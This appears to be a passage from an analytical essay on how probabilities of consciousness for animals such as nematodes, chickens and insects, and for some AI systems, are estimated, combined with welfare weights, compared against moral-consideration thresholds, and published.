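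A similar test applies to very low priors. A commenter on *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* objected that the team had tried only priors that averaged between 10% and 90%, and suggested trying priors as low as one in a million and likelihood ratios as extreme as a million to one. The commenter suspected that the range of results mostly reflects the range of numbers that modellers allow. Known cases somewhat limit which numbers modellers can reasonably choose. With a prior of one in a million and the model's own likelihood ratio for humans, the probability that humans are conscious would be about 28 in a million. Anyone who starts that low and still accepts that humans are conscious must think that the evidence about humans has a likelihood ratio of around 100 million or more. They would need to explain which traits provide that evidence, and whether chickens, crabs or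 LLMs share them.

For the lowest band, an upper limit is easier to defend than a single figure. An assessor could write "below 1 in 1,000" for plants and add that the evidence gives no way to choose among the smaller probabilities.

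## Using the probabilities and deciding whether to publish them

A probability of consciousness can affect a decision in two ways. In expected-value reasoning, people multiply it by the number of animals and by how much each animal's welfare counts. In threshold reasoning, they only check whether it is high enough for the animals to deserve consideration. An error that invalidates one kind of reasoning may not affect the other.

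### Multiplying by the number of animals

Suppose a charity could help either a billion roundworms or 500 chickens for the same money, and that helping a conscious worm does one hundred-thousandth as much good as helping a conscious chicken. The three assessors behind Duffy's prior for the roundworm *C. elegans* disagreed so much that its mean is 0.078 and its median is 0.005. The mean implies an expected 78 million conscious worms, and helping them would do as much good as helping 780 conscious chickens. The median implies 5 million, equivalent to 50 conscious chickens. Duffy's probability for chickens is 0.876, so the expected number of conscious chickens among the 500 is 438. The charity should therefore help the worms if it uses the mean, and the chickens if it uses the median.

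Calculating an expected total requires the mean, but nearly all of this mean depends on Duffy's range for "probably no". The charity would therefore be choosing worms because of a cut-off in a footnote.

People make such calculations about real projects. Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, estimated how projects meant to help people or farmed animals affect soil nematodes (roundworms), mites and springtails. The projects change how much land people farm, and therefore how many soil animals there are. Grilo derived the weight given to each soil animal from Rethink Priorities' figures for larger animals, which already include a probability of sentience.

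The table shows Grilo's estimates of the benefit to soil animals divided by the benefit to the intended beneficiaries, and how these ratios would change if all the soil animals were less likely to be conscious. The factor of 15.6 is the worm's mean divided by its median. The factor of 680 would reduce Rethink Priorities' final estimate for the worm from 6.8% to one in 10,000. Nick Laing, who commented on the post, puts the probability even lower.

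| Project and intended beneficiaries | Grilo's ratio | If 15.6 times less likely | If 680 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns (hens) | 28.2 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Broiler welfare campaigns (chickens raised for meat) | 444 | 28 | 0.7 |
| GiveWell's top charities (people) | 87,600 | 5,600 | 130 |

With the smaller correction, the effects on soil animals are still larger than the intended effects in every row. With the larger correction, the effects on chickens are larger than those on soil animals, but the effects on people are still smaller. The effects on people would be larger only if the probability for soil animals fell below about one in a million.

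The ratios also depend on whether life is good or bad for soil animals. Grilo's best guess, with a probability of only 58.7%, is that nematodes suffer more than they enjoy, so a project that reduces their numbers helps them. If their lives are good, the same project harms them. Grilo argues that this doubt is no reason to leave them out. Suppose a project is certain to give farmed animals the equivalent of one year of healthy human life. It also has a 30% chance of harming nematodes by the equivalent of 1,000 such years, a 20% chance of benefiting them by the same amount, and otherwise almost no effect on them. The expected loss to nematodes is 100 years, so the project does more harm than good. The arithmetic is right, but swapping the 30% and 20% would turn an overall expected loss of 99 years into a gain of 101, and guesses about nematodes' lives are hardly precise enough to rule that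 out.

The weight given to each animal's welfare can matter more than the probability. In the discussion of Grilo's post, Bob Fischer, who led the Moral Weight Project, considered a worm with a 0.5% chance of being conscious, graded "likely yes" on five of 80 relevant traits. Its weight would be 0.005 × 0.875 × 5/80, or about 0.00027 of a human's. Laing replaced the 0.5% with 6.8% and got 0.0037. Fischer did not endorse either figure for real worms. Grilo thinks the probability is above 6.8% but uses a weight of about 0.0000065, 42 times lower than in Fischer's example. The difference must therefore come mainly from assumptions about how much a conscious worm could feel.

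Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, considers this second question the decisive one. Someone could be certain that shrimps and insects feel pain and still think they feel too little to take priority over pigs. Derek Shiller, of the Digital Consciousness Model, disagreed in a reply, arguing that a small brain makes it much more likely that an animal feels nothing, but not much more likely that it has only faint feelings. On that view, anyone who grants that shrimps are conscious should allow a reasonable chance that their feelings are about as intense as ours. An error in the probability of consciousness then carries over almost fully to the expected total. Buhler answered that not knowing how two animals compare may be a reason to suspend judgement rather than to treat them as roughly equal.

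In the same discussion, Grilo also objected to averaging several views when nobody can justify their weights. Suppose 60% of seven-year-olds say that gravity weakens with the second power of distance, 20% say the 20th power and 20% say the 200th. The average power is 45.2, which is absurd, even though most of the children were right. The worm's mean prior has the same weakness if the highest of the three assessments comes from a misunderstanding of what Waldhorn meant.

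### Passing a threshold

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a stranger promises you an enormous reward if you hand over your wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, handing over the wallet has a positive expected value if the reward is large enough. Laura Duffy and Laing both think the argument about nematodes is similar. Duffy declined to give a new probability for nematodes but thought it was close enough to zero for the comparison to hold. Fischer supports using the project's models only for animals that have already passed some threshold of plausibility.

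Grilo objects that treating a small probability as zero makes the number of animals irrelevant, however large. Grilo also asks why the project covered silkworms, with a probability of 8.2%, but not nematodes, with 6.8%. Duffy replies that Fischer regarded adult insects as the limit of the method and included young ones, such as silkworms, only to see what the models implied. Duffy also thinks the method is unsuitable for organisms without a complex brain or nervous system. This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but it depends on a judgement about nervous systems rather than on the published probabilities, which are similar for silkworms and nematodes.

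*Are you overestimating the importance of the probability of sentience?* defends acting on small probabilities with the example of seat belts. Drivers in Great Britain wear them although there were only 2.7 road deaths per billion miles driven by cars in 2024, or about 1.7 per 100 million trips of 10 km. But a seat belt costs almost nothing, and over billions of trips belts are practically certain to save lives, whereas all the money spent on nematode welfare is wasted if nematodes aren't conscious. Someone who wants to limit the risk of achieving nothing could therefore prefer to help chickens even if the expected value is lower. Clatterbuck discusses the choice between such animals in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, part of a Rethink Priorities series on alternatives to maximising expected value.

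The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with at least a one in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will reach this threshold by 2030. They think the right threshold is much lower, but chose this one so that sceptics couldn't accuse them of picking a number to suit their conclusion. Passing the threshold doesn't settle how much the being's interests count. People could multiply those interests by the probability, or take precautions as if the being were certainly conscious. They could also ignore some risks to beings that pass the threshold. If a being has a one in 40 chance of having moral standing, and an action has a one in 40 chance of harming it if it does, the chance of a morally relevant harm is one in 1,600, which is below one in 1,000.

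*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) sets a threshold without a number. For a system to be a "sentience candidate", the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of good or bad feelings that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. It does not have to show that sentience is likely, but being unable to rule sentience out is not enough.

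Birch explains "realistic" by listing five positions on which brain mechanisms sentience requires. The narrowest requires mechanisms found only in primates, while the broadest requires only a midbrain or something that does similar work, such as the central complex in insect brains. Birch thinks scientists could agree that all five deserve to be taken seriously in practice, even though they disagree about which is true. Adult insects can therefore be candidates even though they would not be sentient on three of the five positions. Birch classes nematodes as an "investigation priority". Animals in this group do not qualify as candidates now but might after more research, and human activity affects them in ways that might then call for precautions.

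The UK intelligence scale starts "realistic possibility" at 40%, which Birch considers too high. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo, Birch and colleagues write that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious, robustly agentic or both in the near future. A reader who applied the UK scale would take this to mean a probability of at least 40%, which is 400 times the threshold that Sebo and Long propose.

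With a numerical threshold, an error matters only if it moves the probability across the threshold. The worm's mean (7.8%) and median (0.5%) are both above one in 1,000, so the choice between them makes no difference here, although it reversed the charity's decision. It also makes no difference whether "probably yes" means 30% or 77.5% for a fruit fly. The lowest band causes a problem because Duffy's range for "very probably no" is 0% to 10%. Its midpoint, 5%, is 50 times the threshold, so even plants and bacteria would deserve moral consideration. If two other assessors gave them 0%, the average of the three would still be 1.7%.

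Whether a system passes a numerical threshold can also depend on the prior. The Digital Consciousness Model gives the chatbot ELIZA a 0.6% probability of being conscious with a prior of 1/6, which passes the threshold, but only 0.03% with a prior of 1%, which fails. The model's result therefore can't show by itself that ELIZA deserves consideration.

Whether an animal meets Birch's threshold depends on how assessors grade the evidence and treat gaps, not on the numerical range a codebook assigns to a verdict such as "probably no". For example, Grilo quotes Kristin Andrews's argument that *C. elegans* satisfies at least four of the eight LSE criteria, those for nociceptors, integrative brain regions, responses to painkillers and associative learning. Under the LSE's counting rule, this would be "substantial evidence" of sentience. Waldhorn had doubted that the worm has a suitable region for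 integrating information, but Andrews cites a 2021 map of its nerve ring that shows separate circuits bringing sensory information together. Such findings could change the worm's status under Birch's definitions.

Once an animal has passed Birch's threshold, Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. Experts would describe the risks in standardised probability words and state their confidence separately. Birch doesn't want experts' subjective probabilities to dictate the policy through a cost-benefit analysis. To understand the probability words, the panels would need each word's numerical range printed beside it.

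### The dispute over publication

Before the Rethink Priorities team considered publishing such figures, *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser, 2017) gave probabilities for several animals and for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The first column is for consciousness as people usually understand it from the human case, and the second is for any kind of consciousness that Muehlhauser would intuitively care about morally.

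| | Consciousness in the usual sense | Consciousness that matters morally to Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | over 99% | over 99% |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo | under 5% | under 5% |

Muehlhauser arrived at the figures by intuition and only afterwards looked for what seemed to be influencing them. The main factors were evolutionary distance from humans, similarity of the brain, sophistication of behaviour and number of neurons. Muehlhauser called the figures "made-up" but gave two reasons for publishing them: people's decisions already imply something like probabilities, since they treat fish differently from rocks, and numbers make it easier for others to disagree productively.

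Muehlhauser was unsure whether anyone should act on the figures, but the project led Open Philanthropy to look into grants for fish welfare. Muehlhauser had found no good reason to think fish much less likely to be conscious than chickens, people harm far more fish, and some ways of helping them seemed cheap. This argument required only that the two probabilities, 60% and 70%, be roughly similar, so it would have held even with large errors in both.

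Two years later, the four members of the Rethink Priorities team split evenly over whether to publish probabilities. They compromised on an unofficial essay, in which each could give a personal view.

Schukraft mainly feared that readers would skip the reasoning and put the numbers straight into a cost-effectiveness analysis, because "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets". Davis published numbers but thought it "probably foolhardy" to use the point estimates this way, and recommended ranges. Hurford hoped that the warnings and visible disagreement would stop readers from giving the figures too much weight.

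Schukraft's prediction was largely right. Within four years, Duffy had turned the categories and numbers into inputs for estimates of animal welfare. Grilo named four organisations that use the resulting estimates, including Animal Charity Evaluators and Rethink Priorities. Grilo also cited the 6.8% probability of sentience for nematodes as Rethink Priorities' own view. Duffy replied that nobody should read it that way, and that the team didn't "put much stock" in its probabilities of sentience. This surprised Laing, because the published welfare estimates had been multiplied by those probabilities.

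But most of the 6.8% came from Waldhorn, who had refused to give any numbers. Withholding them didn't stop others from choosing numbers and using them. Duffy was able to trace the problem to the phrase "probably no" because Davis and Hurford had published much lower figures. This supports Hurford's argument that numbers make disagreements more precise, and Davis's argument that readers should be able to see how the research had affected the team's beliefs.

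Schukraft's second argument was that estimates for single species are of little use. A practical project is likely to affect insects or nematodes in general, and an estimate for *Drosophila melanogaster* or *C. elegans* may not apply to the larger group. Davis warned against extending the figures even to other members of the same genus. This matters because participants in the later debate treated an estimate for *C. elegans* as an estimate for the nematodes in the world's soil. However, replacing the numbers with verbal labels would not make them easier to generalise.

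Schukraft also pointed out that a 25% chance for social insects and a 95% chance for birds wouldn't show which to help without estimates of how much each animal's welfare counts. The Moral Weight Project later tried to supply those estimates, which made the probabilities more useful but errors in them matter more.

Waldhorn worried that numbers would oversimplify the question and lead people to underestimate the need for research. This is a risk when a number is published alone, but Waldhorn's own "probably no" also does not distinguish neglected animals from well-studied ones. Muehlhauser published a long list of possible research projects along with the probabilities, so it is possible to give numbers and still make clear what remains unknown.

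The argument about credibility is harder to assess. Schukraft feared that biologists would be less willing to work with a young, non-academic organisation if it published probabilities that no reputable journal would accept. Schukraft's evidence was a personal reaction to forecasts such as a 16% chance that Latin America would dominate the market for plant-based seafood by 2025, which gave the impression that the forecaster didn't appreciate how complex the matter was. Biologists may react the same way. However, 16 experts were willing to give credences about language models for the Digital Consciousness Model, though this doesn't show how many others were put off by such work.

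Avoiding numbers doesn't guarantee credibility either. Juanchich and colleagues found that a word such as "unlikely" can make a scientist seem to disagree with other scientists. One of the 2019 essay's four authors later wrote that the essay had helped to make a credible case for invertebrate welfare, but was referring to the effective altruism movement, which is more used to numerical estimates than most biologists are.

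On balance, the case for publishing is stronger if people will use the assessment in calculations anyway. Schukraft's alternative, recording estimates privately until the methods improved, would have avoided misuse of the team's own numbers. But once Waldhorn's ordered categories were public, readers who needed numbers could supply their own.

### What a report should state

A report on an animal or AI system should give enough detail for readers to use the assessment without guessing what the assessor meant. The example below, for *C. elegans*, uses an invented range, best guess and prior.

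| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and taxon | *C. elegans* has some subjective experience; the assessment does not cover other nematodes |
| Label | Probably not conscious |
| Range | 0.5% to 10%, with a best guess of 3% |
| Evidence | For: nociceptors and several kinds of learning. Against: highly stereotyped escape from heat. Disputed: trade-offs when hungry, and how the worm integrates information |
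| Gaps | No evidence on about 45% of the markers; the assessor left these out instead of counting them as absent |
| Prior | 1% |
| Spread between assessors | Davis: under 1%. Hurford: under 2%. Waldhorn: "probably no", without a number |

Whoever chooses the label should also choose the range, and the report should give both wherever it states its verdict. If the range is a guess at what someone else meant, the report should say so in the same place, not in a footnote.

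Stating the prior lets readers replace it with their own. In the example, the evidence raised the assessor's credence from 1% to 3%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3. A reader who accepts that ratio but started at 10% should end up at about 25%. Muehlhauser's figures are harder to adapt. Muehlhauser trusted published studies less than most researchers do, and thought this pulled the estimates towards a starting point of around 50%. That pull may have lowered the figure for chimpanzees and raised the one for crabs, but readers can't tell by how much.

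The report should give each assessor's figure as well as any average, so readers can see whether one person's figure largely determines the average. If it also estimates how much an animal's welfare counts, it should give that estimate before multiplying it by the probability of consciousness. Laing suggested this to Rethink Priorities as one way to handle doubts about its probabilities. Someone who rejects a 6.8% probability that a worm is conscious could then substitute another figure and keep the rest of the calculation.
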